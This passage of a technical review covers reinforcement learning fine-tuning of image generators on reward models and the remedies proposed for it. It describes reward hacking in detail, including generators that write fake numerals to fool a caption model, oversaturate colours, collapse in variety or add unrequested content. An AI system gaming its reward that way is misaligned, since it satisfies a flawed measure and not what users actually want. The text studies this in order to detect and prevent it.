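In its basic form, the adjustment follows the direction

E[ Σ ∇ log *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ, *c*) × *r* ],

where *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ, *c*) is the probability of moving from one noisy image to the next for prompt *c*, and *r* is the score of the finished image. The sum runs over the steps, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and E is the average over many chains. The program can calculate each probability exactly because the fresh noise follows a bell curve around the network's prediction. Making a step more likely means moving that prediction toward the image that the step actually produced.

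The score doesn't show which steps or parts of the picture raised it, so every step in a high-scoring chain gets the same credit, including steps that made the picture worse. Over thousands of images, the helpful steps turn up more often in high-scoring chains, and the effects of chance tend to cancel out. The method therefore needs many images, but it works with any score that a program can compute. Black and colleagues also kept each adjustment very small by removing the incentive to change a step's probability by more than 0.01 percent at a time.

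### What each reward produced

Training for small files removed the backgrounds and smoothed the animals. Training for large files added sharp edges and high-frequency noise, which JPEG compresses poorly. Training for the LAION score turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings.

Black and colleagues chose the models described above by eye. According to the paper's appendix, they looked for the last saved version of each model before its images began to deteriorate. They could not have relied on the reward to choose, since it can keep rising as the images get worse. When training for large files continued, the animals disappeared and only noise remained. As with the old compression measures, the largest files are noise and the smallest are blank images. The small-file reward includes nothing for keeping the animal in the image. The animal probably remained because the model started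 out drawing animals and training stopped in time.

The appendix doesn't describe what happens when training for the LAION score continues, but Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *PRDP* with 128,000 scored images. The average score rose from 5.49 to 9.52 out of 10. By then the model ignored the prompt and generated similar pictures for every animal. This didn't reduce its reward because the LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input.

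Black and colleagues tried a fourth reward that did depend on the prompt. LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, described each image, and the reward was the similarity between this description and the prompt. Images for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" matched their prompts much better after training. Most of them also became more like cartoons, although the reward didn't specify a style. LLaVA may recognize cartoons more easily, or the original model's training data may have shown animals on bicycles mostly in cartoons. So a shift toward drawings does not have to come from an aesthetic score.

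For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the model learned to write something like the number into the picture, for example "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA scored the text as evidence of six turtles. File size can't be gamed this way, because the program measures it directly. The failure with large files came entirely from rewarding a quantity that nobody wanted to maximize for its own sake, while the LLaVA reward had a sensible goal but measured it wrongly.

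Black and colleagues did not ask people to rate any of these pictures, so their study shows how the images changed but not whether anyone liked the drawings better than the naturalistic animals.

### The same rewards on faces

In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) repeated the three experiments with a model that generates faces. They also measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of image a collection contains. Ten equally common and completely different kinds would score 10. The table gives the results of Black and colleagues' method for 2,142 images from each model.

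| Reward | Average before | Average after | Variety before | Variety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION score | 5.11 | 5.55 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| Small files | 17.3 (file size) | 5.3 | 10.3 | 13.0 |
| Large files | 17.3 (file size) | 21.6 | 10.3 | 8.6 |

Training for the LAION score removed more than half the variety and raised the score by less than half a point. The new faces clustered around the face that had scored highest among the original model's images. This mode collapse began long before the score reached extreme values.

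Barceló and colleagues measured similarity between images with CLIP, the network whose output the LAION predictor also uses. Since the predictor rewards embeddings that point in one direction, raising its score might reduce the variety measured with CLIP without making the pictures look more alike. But variety also fell when the researchers compared raw pixels, from 2.8 to 1.5, so the pictures had become more alike.

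Rewarding small files instead increased variety, even though the average file shrank by 69 percent. So the algorithm doesn't always reduce variety, at least at this stage of training. The increase isn't necessarily an improvement, because a Vendi score also rises when a model produces strange images that the original model would never have made. The researchers also stopped each run at a point they judged stable, so they may not have optimized the model equally hard for all three rewards.

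Most of the change happened early in the denoising process. Barceló and colleagues had a trained model begin an image and the original model finish it. Even when they switched halfway, the result differed little from what the trained model would have made alone. The early steps settle large features such as the shape of a face, and the later ones fill in details. The researchers therefore tried training from partly denoised images, choosing the starting step automatically. The LAION score then rose to 5.41, a gain about two-thirds as large as the original, while variety fell only to 9.6.

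### Following the gradient

Reinforcement learning uses only the score of each image, but the LAION predictor also has a gradient, which shows how each pixel affects that score. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) traced this gradient back through the denoising process to the generator's weights, then changed the weights in the direction that raised the score.

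This raised the LAION score more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did. Black and colleagues' reinforcement learning method reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. That figure comes from a rerun Black did for Clark and colleagues, because a bug in the original code for the LAION reward had made the published results wrong.

Computing gradients through only the last of the 50 steps worked better than computing them through all 50, because the gradients grew unmanageably large over that many steps. Training still affected every step, since the model uses the same weights throughout. To save memory, Clark and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

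The images improved at first, but then collapsed into very similar pictures with high scores. A faster method reaches this point sooner, so developers have less time to notice the problem. Clark and colleagues saw this speed as an advantage because it quickly reveals gaps between what a reward measures and what people want.

They also repeated the file-size experiments with a version of JPEG that has usable gradients. Their slightly different reward measured how closely an image matched its own copy after fourfold compression. Training for a close match again produced plain backgrounds and smooth animals. Training for a poor match produced dense, intricate texture and, when taken too far, an octopus with more than eight arms. Two quite different algorithms led to similar pictures, so their look seems to come mainly from the reward.

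The preference for art may also come from the reward. Clark and colleagues searched for prompts that would raise the LAION score of the untrained model's images. The best prompt they found began "A stunning beautiful oil painting of" and ended with a request for cinematic, golden-hour light.

### Why the images become alike

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that collapse is the optimal result of training for average reward alone. The average can't exceed the highest score any image gets, and it reaches that score only if the model always produces a top-scoring image. Sometimes producing a second image that scores 0.01 lower would reduce the average, however different and attractive that image is. If several images tied for the top score, any mixture of them would be equally good, but exact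 ties are unlikely with a learned predictor.

Clark and colleagues took the collapse as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards, whereas Jena and colleagues use this proof to attribute it to the goal of maximizing the average reward. The proof is convincing about variety, because even a perfect measure of how much people like an image on average would leave only one picture per prompt. But the quality of the reward still matters, because a perfect measure would leave the picture people like best on average, while a flawed one could leave a picture that hardly anyone likes.

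The proof also explains why one of Clark and colleagues' remedies failed. They randomly switched off up to 95 percent of the aesthetic predictor during training to keep the generator from adapting to one fixed score. The images collapsed anyway, because the average over all the random versions of the predictor is itself a fixed score with its own best image.

A KL penalty changes the goal itself. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the original model produces image *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability after training. The new goal is to maximize

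Σ *q*(*x*) *r*(*x*) − β Σ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)),

where the first sum is the average reward, the second is the KL divergence from the original model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Combining the two sums gives

−β Σ *q*(*x*) log[ *q*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β)) ].

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between *q* and a distribution proportional to *p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best choice is therefore

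*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Deng and colleagues prove the same result for whole chains of denoising steps, whose probabilities a program can calculate, unlike those of finished images.

Suppose a model can draw only three images, with scores of 5, 6 and 7, and it draws the highest-scoring one least often. The last column gives the effective number of different images, calculated from the entropy in the same way as a Vendi score.

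| Training | Score 5 | Score 6 | Score 7 | Average score | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 10% | 5.50 | 2.5 |
| β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 6.06 | 3.0 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% | 6.94 | 1.2 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7.00 | 1.0 |

Each additional point of score multiplies an image's relative probability by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 55 when β is 0.25. A mild reward can increase variety at first, as it does here, because it makes a rare image more common, but a stronger one reduces variety sharply. In this example, going from β = 0.25 to no penalty adds only 0.06 to the average score and removes the little variety left.

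The formula also shows how the penalty limits exploitation of the score's errors. An image that the original model never draws keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. If an image is a million times rarer than another, its score has to be 13.8 × β points higher for the two to become equally likely. With β at 1, that gap is larger than the entire LAION scale. With β at 0.25, it is about 3.5 points, and a bad error in the score could be that large.

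### Paying for variety with reward

Deng and colleagues based their training method, Proximal Reward Difference Prediction (PRDP), on this formula. For any two images from the same prompt, training should multiply the probability of the first relative to the second by exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β). PRDP generates pairs of images and adjusts the model until their relative probabilities have changed by the right amounts. The supplement to *PRDP* compares several penalties for the 45 animals. The training did not use PickScore or HPSv2, which are scores from preference reward models that take the prompt into account.

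| Model | LAION score | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.49 | 0.2155 | 0.2836 |
| Black and colleagues' method, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.1989 | 0.2629 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2038 | 0.2647 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2199 | 0.2794 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2212 | 0.2841 |

With the weakest penalty, the model again drew similar images for every prompt. With the strongest, the LAION score still rose by almost two points, and the other two scores were at least as high as before training. A developer who cares about more than the LAION score would choose this model, although its LAION score is the lowest of the four trained models. Making this choice requires another measure, and here both of the others come from neural networks.

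The values of β in this table are on a different scale from those in the three-image example. The published code averages over the 50 denoising steps, while the formula sums over them, so a β of 10 in the code is roughly equivalent to 0.2 in the formula.

Clark and colleagues preferred a simpler remedy. After training, they multiplied the LoRA weights by a number below 1, which gives a model between the original and the trained one. When they trained on HPSv2 and checked the results with PickScore, this scaling worked better than a KL penalty or stopping the training early. Jena and colleagues later showed that, under certain assumptions, scaling amounts to a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the original ones. Users can also adjust the scaling after training, while each new KL weight requires another training run.

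The comparison was not an entirely fair test of the KL penalty, because Clark and colleagues calculated it only at the last denoising step. If the early steps determine most of an image's structure, as Barceló and colleagues found, a penalty on the last step does little to preserve variety. The two scores also come from the same base network, so a generator might inflate both in the same way.

Jena and colleagues tested the remedies more broadly. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its larger successor, SDXL, on PickScore and on HPSv2, then plotted reward against several measures of variety. Variety generally fell as reward rose, but some remedies preserved more variety than others at the same reward. Neither scaling the weights nor adding a KL penalty is clearly better in general. Scaling tended to do better for models trained on PickScore, and the penalty seemed to do better for those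 trained on HPSv2. Clark and colleagues had found the opposite for HPSv2, although they judged success by another reward instead of variety.

The best penalty weight also differed between the models. SDXL produced good images with a weight of 10, but the smaller model broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Testing each value took a separate four-hour run on eight high-end graphics processors.

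In the remedy Jena and colleagues proposed, the original model controls the first denoising steps, which settle the composition, and the trained model gradually takes over for the details. In most of their tests, this preserved more variety at a given reward than either scaling or a KL penalty.

They also asked people to judge the images, which the other studies had not done. The 36 participants compared sets of nine images for the same prompt, one set from the ordinary trained model and one from the mixture of the two models. In more than 1,500 votes, they preferred the mixture for both variety and quality. The votes don't show whether the mixture is better than scaling or a KL penalty, because participants compared it only with a model that had no protection against collapse. Showing nine images at once was important because people rating single images can't tell that the next eight would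 look almost the same.

### The methods that came next

Developers have since moved on from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the training methods of 2023. Black and colleagues' algorithm worked for a few hundred prompts but became unstable when Deng and colleagues tried it on more than 100,000. The algorithm compares each image's score with the average for its prompt, and with so many prompts, each was used only about five times, too few for a reliable average.

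Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) avoids this problem by generating a group of images for each prompt and comparing them only with each other. Flow-GRPO adapts it to current flow-matching models such as FLUX.dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which also turn noise into images step by step. Newer methods that follow the reward's gradient, such as VGG-Flow, also work with these models. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) evaluates VGG-Flow by plotting reward against diversity.

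Comparing images within a group can exaggerate tiny differences in score. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.281 and 0.282 equivalent to scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) attributes some reward hacking to this, because common rewards give nearly equal scores to images from the same prompt. Most of the training then optimizes for differences that may be meaningless.

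The newer methods still reduce variety. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* that Flow-GRPO produced very similar portraits and living rooms. Developers of language models often counter this loss by keeping the model's choices random enough. That doesn't work for flow models, because the amount of random noise at each step is fixed in advance and stays the same even as the model's predictions all move toward one kind of picture. Once a model stops producing some kind of image, that kind can't earn any reward, so the reward can't steer training back toward it. *PAST* (August 2026) still described reward hacking in diffusion models as unresolved.

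## Training on people's choices between images

The LAION score does not depend on the prompt, so a beautiful picture scores just as high when it shows the wrong thing. The stated scores it learns from are also numerical ratings, which some people give more generously than others. A preference reward model learns instead from people's choices between two images made for the same prompt. A harsh rater and a generous one can agree on which picture is better. The network also receives the prompt, so its score can reflect whether the picture shows what the user asked for.

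### From choices to scores

Developers usually turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for ranking things by paired comparisons. If images A and B have the scores *s*(A) and *s*(B), the probability that a person chooses A is

*P*(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))).

Suppose two pictures of a fox in the snow score 2 and 1. The formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73 percent, that someone will choose the first. If they do, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If they choose the other picture, training narrows the gap by nearly three times as much, because that choice was less expected. If 75 of 100 people choose the first picture, the gap that fits best is ln(75/25), or about 1.1.

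Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding 10 to both doesn't change the prediction. A high score therefore means that an image would probably beat the alternatives people saw, which may all have been poor.

Like an average rating, the formula treats disagreement and indifference alike. A 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.41 whether everyone found the two pictures nearly equal or two groups had strong, opposite tastes.

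Small preferences can add up to a large predicted one. Suppose each picture in a series has slightly stronger colors than the one before, and 60 percent of people prefer it to that one. Each step multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after ten steps they are about 58 to 1. The formula therefore predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer the last picture to the first, but the last picture may look garish. Training corrects the prediction only if people have compared pictures that extreme.

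### PickScore and HPSv2

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected people's choices through a free website. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. The researchers used 583,747 of these comparisons, from 4,375 users, to retrain a version of CLIP. Like the original CLIP, the resulting scorer, PickScore, measures how well an image's embedding matches its prompt's, but the retraining shifted the scores to favor the images users chose.

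For *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 57 people instead. For each training prompt, one of them ranked four images, which gives six pairs. The resulting score, HPSv2, also comes from a retrained CLIP. The table shows how often each score picked the image a person had preferred, on three sets of choices kept for testing. The middle set comes from *ImageReward* (2023), which introduced another preference model.

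| Predictor | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPSv2's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION score | 56.8% | 57.4% | 76.8% |
| First version of HPS | 66.7% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| PickScore | 70.5% | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| HPSv2 | – | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| Another person | 68.0% | 65.3% | 78.1% |

On Pick-a-Pic, the LAION score did no better than chance, which is 56.8 percent because ties earn half points. PickScore beat human judges by 2.5 points, a result Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman. But the judges were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess from a short prompt what a stranger wanted. With only 500 test pairs, the lead could also be due to luck.

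The LAION score looks much better on HPSv2's test set because many of those pairs compare an image from a good generator with one from a bad generator. When one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from the older GLIDE, two people agreed 93 percent of the time. When the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion, they agreed only 65 percent of the time. ImageReward's test set contains only Stable Diffusion images, and HPSv2's accuracy there is 66 percent. Reinforcement learning mostly compares images that one generator made for one prompt, so this accuracy is a better guide to the reward's reliability during training than accuracy on HPSv2's own test set.

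Even so, these scores can help choose among images. Kirstain and colleagues generated many candidates per prompt, some with added phrases such as "award-winning," and used different scores to pick the best. Human raters preferred PickScore's choice to the LAION score's choice 85 percent of the time, and to an ordinary image from the same generator 71 percent of the time. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore sometimes ranked a prettier image above one that followed the prompt more closely.

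### Larger models and more votes

Newer preference models replace CLIP with larger networks that can answer questions about pictures, and learn from more comparisons. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used 1.17 million comparisons. Its model outputs an average score and an uncertainty for each image, so that uncertain judgments influence training less.

The researchers also favored judgments on which people agree. Annotators for HPSv3 first had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs that professional artists had judged. Between 9 and 19 annotators compared each pair, except those taken from the image service Midjourney, and the researchers trained only on pairs with very high agreement. This removes careless answers, but also pairs that divide people by taste. The older kind of score also influenced which real photographs entered the collection, because the researchers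 used an aesthetic predictor to keep only the top 10 percent in each category.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead handles differences in taste by fitting a separate reward to each of the 631 most active Pick-a-Pic users. It tests each reward on 50 of that user's choices.

The largest of these collections belongs to Arena, a company on whose website visitors vote between images from two unnamed generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward on about five million of Arena's votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators.

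### Vivid colors and deformed rackets

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of different rewards on the same generator. They trained Janus-Pro, which can both interpret and generate images, in separate runs of about 3,000 steps. One run used HPSv2 as the reward, and another rewarded images in which an object detector found the requested objects. A third used a network that estimates whether an image matches its prompt, and a fourth combined HPSv2 with the object detector.

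Training on HPSv2 gave the pictures vivid backgrounds and striking colors, then made them oversaturated and unrealistic. The LAION score rose along with HPSv2, while measures of how well the pictures matched their prompts fell. Shortly after 1,200 steps, the scores began to collapse. Training on the object detector and the matching network had nearly the opposite effect, producing plain scenes with one clear subject and lower aesthetic scores.

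All four runs produced deformed objects, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair shared a prompt, and people had judged one clean and the other deformed.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Deformed image higher | Accuracy, ties counted as half |
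|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Purpose-built artifact detector | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPSv2 did about as well as random guessing. The LAION score did worse, by slightly more than chance would easily explain. ImageReward may have done better because its annotators rated the fidelity of each image as well as ranking the images overall. A score can therefore predict choices between ordinary images quite well and still miss a defect that anyone would notice. When training makes such defects more common, the reward does little to discourage them.

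The artifact detector in the last row is a general vision-language model that receives an image and a question about whether the image contains unrealistic errors. Its score is the probability of the answer "no" relative to "yes." Hong and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrote the question to reduce the detector's mistakes on about 200 example images. They don't say whether they kept these examples separate from the 202 test pairs, so the 80 percent figure may be somewhat too high.

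They then repeated the training with the detector's score as an additional reward. The results below are for prompts that require world knowledge, such as a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded all the images.

| Generator | Training | Match with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Janus-Pro | None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
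| Small Janus-Pro | HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Small Janus-Pro | HPSv2 and artifact detector | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Large Janus-Pro | None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Large Janus-Pro | HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Large Janus-Pro | HPSv2 and artifact detector | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

For the small model, adding the detector raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered aesthetic quality from 0.61 to 0.55. But even training on HPSv2 alone had improved all three grades over the untrained model, so this result doesn't meet the strict definition of reward hacking, which requires a result worse than the starting point. The large model fits that definition more closely. It started out better, so a flawed reward could more easily make it worse, and training on HPSv2 alone did make its pictures less realistic and slightly worse at matching the prompt.

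The drop in aesthetic quality is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues attribute it to less exaggerated color, so GPT-4o's aesthetic grade may partly share HPSv2's bias toward saturated pictures. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports that the detector also improved results on a third benchmark, but another network graded those results too, and nobody asked people which images they liked.

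### Five million votes and a veto

Ban and colleagues worked with much stronger generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4. They first trained FLUX.2-dev only on the Arena reward, which was based on five million votes. The reward kept rising, but image quality soon stopped improving and then declined. In comparisons judged by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, even the best saved version beat the original model only 51 percent of the time. It also followed prompts less faithfully than the original. After the same kind of training, Ideogram 4 beat its original version only 27 percent of the time.

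Ban and colleagues therefore added rewards based on checklists, or rubrics. For each prompt, a language model wrote about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a requested logo is round, and the reward was the share of questions that a vision-language model answered "yes." Generators can exploit checklists too. Given a prompt for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, a generator trained on votes and a checklist added a solid toy horse, perhaps because a solid horse is easier to recognize. Another checklist therefore penalized unrequested additions, but only when the prompt was strict about what the image should contain. Together, these rewards raised the win rate to 64 percent.

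The researchers then examined 205 cases in which this model still did badly and found two recurring kinds of reward hacking. The model added garbled writing, such as on a napkin, when the prompt hadn't asked for text. It also tended toward photorealism, even when the prompt asked for the style of a storybook illustrator.

Their penalty works as a veto. Let *z* be an image's preference reward, measured relative to the average. If a detector finds one of the two faults, the reward becomes

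*z* − max(*z*, 0).

A flagged image with a reward of 1.5 gets 0, and one with −0.5 stays at −0.5. An image without the fault keeps its reward but earns no bonus, so the generator cannot gain extra reward by learning to pass the check. When Ban and colleagues instead gave a bonus for passing, the win rate was 53 percent, compared with 63 percent for the veto. The check for photorealism compares the image with one the original model made for the same prompt, and it applies only if the prompt asks for another style.

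The veto did not improve the overall result, since the model trained without it had won 64 percent. But the two models failed on different prompts. The one trained with the veto won more often because of clean text and faithfulness to the prompt, and the other because of composition and style. Averaging the two models' weight changes from training produced a model that won 66 percent.

Ban and colleagues also entered some of the models in Arena's public ranking, where people vote without knowing which generator made each image. Arena's ratings use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 percent of votes.

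| Generator | Original | Votes and checklists | Averaged with the veto model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 | 1190.3 | 1202.1 |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 | 1223.5 | – |

Training FLUX.2-dev on votes and checklists raised its rating by 57.5 points, so people should prefer it to the original about 58 percent of the time. Adding the veto and averaging brought another 12 points, less than the margin of error of about 13 on the final rating. Ideogram 4 gained 19.5 points in total, which corresponds to about 53 percent of votes. This kind of training can thus make strong generators somewhat more popular, but the votes do not establish that the veto helped. Ban and colleagues did not put the model trained on the Arena reward alone to a vote, so the evidence that it failed comes from evaluations by other models.

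These are still the best human results for any method in this section. But Ban and colleagues work at Arena, which runs the ranking. The reward was also trained on earlier votes from the same website, so the test shows that Arena's visitors like the images, but other people's tastes may differ.

### Several rewards at once

Combining rewards should help because a picture that exploits one reward may score badly on the others. How much it helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If two equally good rewards have independent errors, averaging the rewards halves the variance of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 10 percent.

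Ban and colleagues' comparisons agree with this. They tried a published recipe that combines three scores based on CLIP (PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP's own measure of how well an image matches its prompt) and, in some stages, adds rewards for correct objects and text. The model trained this way won only 29 percent of comparisons with the original FLUX.2-dev, while one trained with PickScore and the checklists won 58 percent. The two recipes differed in other ways, and Gemini was again the judge, but the result suggests that adding another preference score helps less than adding a measure of something the first score misses.

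Hong and colleagues combined HPSv2 with an object detector, which raised the small model's realism only from 0.45 to 0.48. Its pictures were still oversaturated because neither reward discouraged strong colors. The artifact detector improved realism much more because it addressed a specific gap. But someone has to notice a fault before building a detector for it, and further training may then introduce another.

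### A penalty only where rewards disagree

A KL penalty holds back every change to the generator, including improvements. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies it only to suspicious images. For each image, the method calculates the share of other images in the batch that it beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on the LAION score and ImageReward. An image that beats 95 percent of the batch on the training reward but only 30 and 40 percent on the other two gets 0.95 − 0.35, or 0.60. The penalty applies to the roughly 10 percent of images with the largest differences. The method also periodically updates the reference model so that the penalty doesn't pull the generator back to where it started. It gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

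He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render requested text correctly, and measured image quality with HPSv3, which they did not use in training.

| Training, 600 steps | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO improved text accuracy almost as much as training without a penalty did, and it kept the original model's quality and variety. It was less successful when the reward was for showing the right objects. In that case its HPSv3 score fell to 9.27, below the untrained model's, while an ordinary KL penalty raised the score to 10.17 but increased the reward less. *GARDO* reports no human judgments of these results.

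The method also might not work for a reward that measures beauty. A text-reading program and the LAION score have little in common, so their disagreement is a useful warning. But when Hong and colleagues trained on HPSv2, the LAION score rose too, at least at first, so the method might not have penalized the oversaturated images. The LAION score also wouldn't help much with deformed objects, given its 42 percent accuracy on the paired images.

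*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) instead varies the strength of the KL penalty during training. It reports fewer images with blank white backgrounds while rewards stayed high.

### Flatter rewards

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, address another weakness. In some places, a tiny change to the pixels raises a reward sharply without visibly improving the picture. Methods that follow the reward's gradient are good at finding such places. Kim and Sim therefore replace an image's reward with the lowest reward in its immediate neighborhood, which they estimate as

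*r*(*x* − ρ∇*r*/‖∇*r*‖).

Here *x* is the image, ∇*r* is the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and ρ is the size of a small step. Suppose one image scores 0.30 but drops to 0.20 after this step, while another scores 0.28 and drops to 0.27. The first image scores higher under the ordinary reward, but the second scores higher under the flattened reward. The full method, RSA-FT, makes a similar small change to the generator's weights before calculating the reward.

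When Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, PickScore tended to be lower when HPSv2 was more sensitive to small changes (a correlation of −0.80). They also asked 17 people to compare images from larger generators trained with and without their method, RSA-FT. In four comparisons, people preferred the look of the RSA-FT images 57 to 65 percent of the time, but Kim and Sim caution that the study is too small for firm conclusions.

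Flattening can remove rewards that depend on a precise arrangement of pixels, but it can't remove a broad bias. An oversaturated picture stays oversaturated after a tiny change, so if HPSv2 generally scores such pictures higher, its flattened version will too.

### What people have judged

*GRPO-Guard* is another remedy supported by evidence from people. It corrects a bias in flow-matching models that disables the usual limit on how much one update can raise the probability of a denoising step.

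| Remedy | Reward it was tested with | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists added to votes | Arena votes | About 58% and 53% of votes against the original generators, calculated from ratings |
| Veto and averaging | Arena votes and checklists | A further 12 points, within the margin of error |
| Artifact detector | HPSv2 and others | None |
| GARDO | Correct text and objects | None |
| RSA-FT | HPSv2 | 57–65% against the same training without it, 17 people |
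| GRPO-Guard | Correct text and objects | Preferred for image quality in 100 pairs per task |

The comparisons for RSA-FT and GRPO-Guard show that the remedy improved a training method, but not that people preferred the trained generator to the original. A developer needs to know which one people prefer before deciding whether to train at all. The trained generator can be worse, since user studies in *GDRO* (2026) found that image quality declined as the rewards for correct objects and text rose.

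Human tests of this kind can also be very small. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test in which one of the paper's authors compared images for 30 prompts. With so few comparisons, a method that people like no better than its rival would still win at least 60 percent of them by chance about one time in five.

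## When the user does not want a pretty picture

People sometimes need an image that is ugly, blurred, dull or disturbing. A charity may want a bleak street for a poster about homelessness, and an illustrator may want clashing colors. A preference reward model scores the image together with the prompt, so it could give its highest score to a picture that is ugly in exactly the way the user asked. But most of its training examples reward both beauty and a good match with the prompt, and in these requests the two conflict.

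### Asking for bad lighting

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested such requests in the position paper *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, dull color or missing detail. Ten generators produced one image from each version. The researchers scored both images against the ordinary caption with HPSv3 to see how far a generator would depart from its usual attractive style.

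| Generator | Ordinary prompt | Unattractive prompt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| Flux Dev trained on HPSv2.1 (DanceFlux) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Google's Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux's training also rewarded a good match with the prompt, yet the model scored higher when asked for an unattractive image than the original Flux Dev did when asked for an ordinary one. A language model whose judgments agreed closely with people's compared pairs of images, one made for an ordinary prompt and one for an unattractive prompt, and picked the one that fitted the unattractive prompt better. For DanceFlux, it picked the image made for that prompt only about 36 percent of the time.

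Training on PickScore did less harm. It made the images that were meant to be unattractive prettier, but the share of them that fitted the unattractive prompt better than the ordinary images stayed about the same. Nano Banana's ordinary images scored about as high as Flux Dev's, but its score fell by far the most when it was asked for unattractive images. A generator can therefore make attractive images by default and still make unattractive ones when asked.

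Guo and colleagues also tested whether the scores are higher for images that match the prompt. In one test, they scored both pictures against the unattractive prompt. In another, they generated happy images, edited them to show anger, fear or sadness while changing as little else as possible, and scored both versions against a prompt that asked for the negative emotion. The table shows how often the matching image got the higher rating on each score. Guessing would give 50 percent.

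| Score | Unattractive image | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, not trained on preferences | 97% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| PickScore | 85% | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | 76% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv2 (version 2.1 in the first column) | 57% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | 38% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

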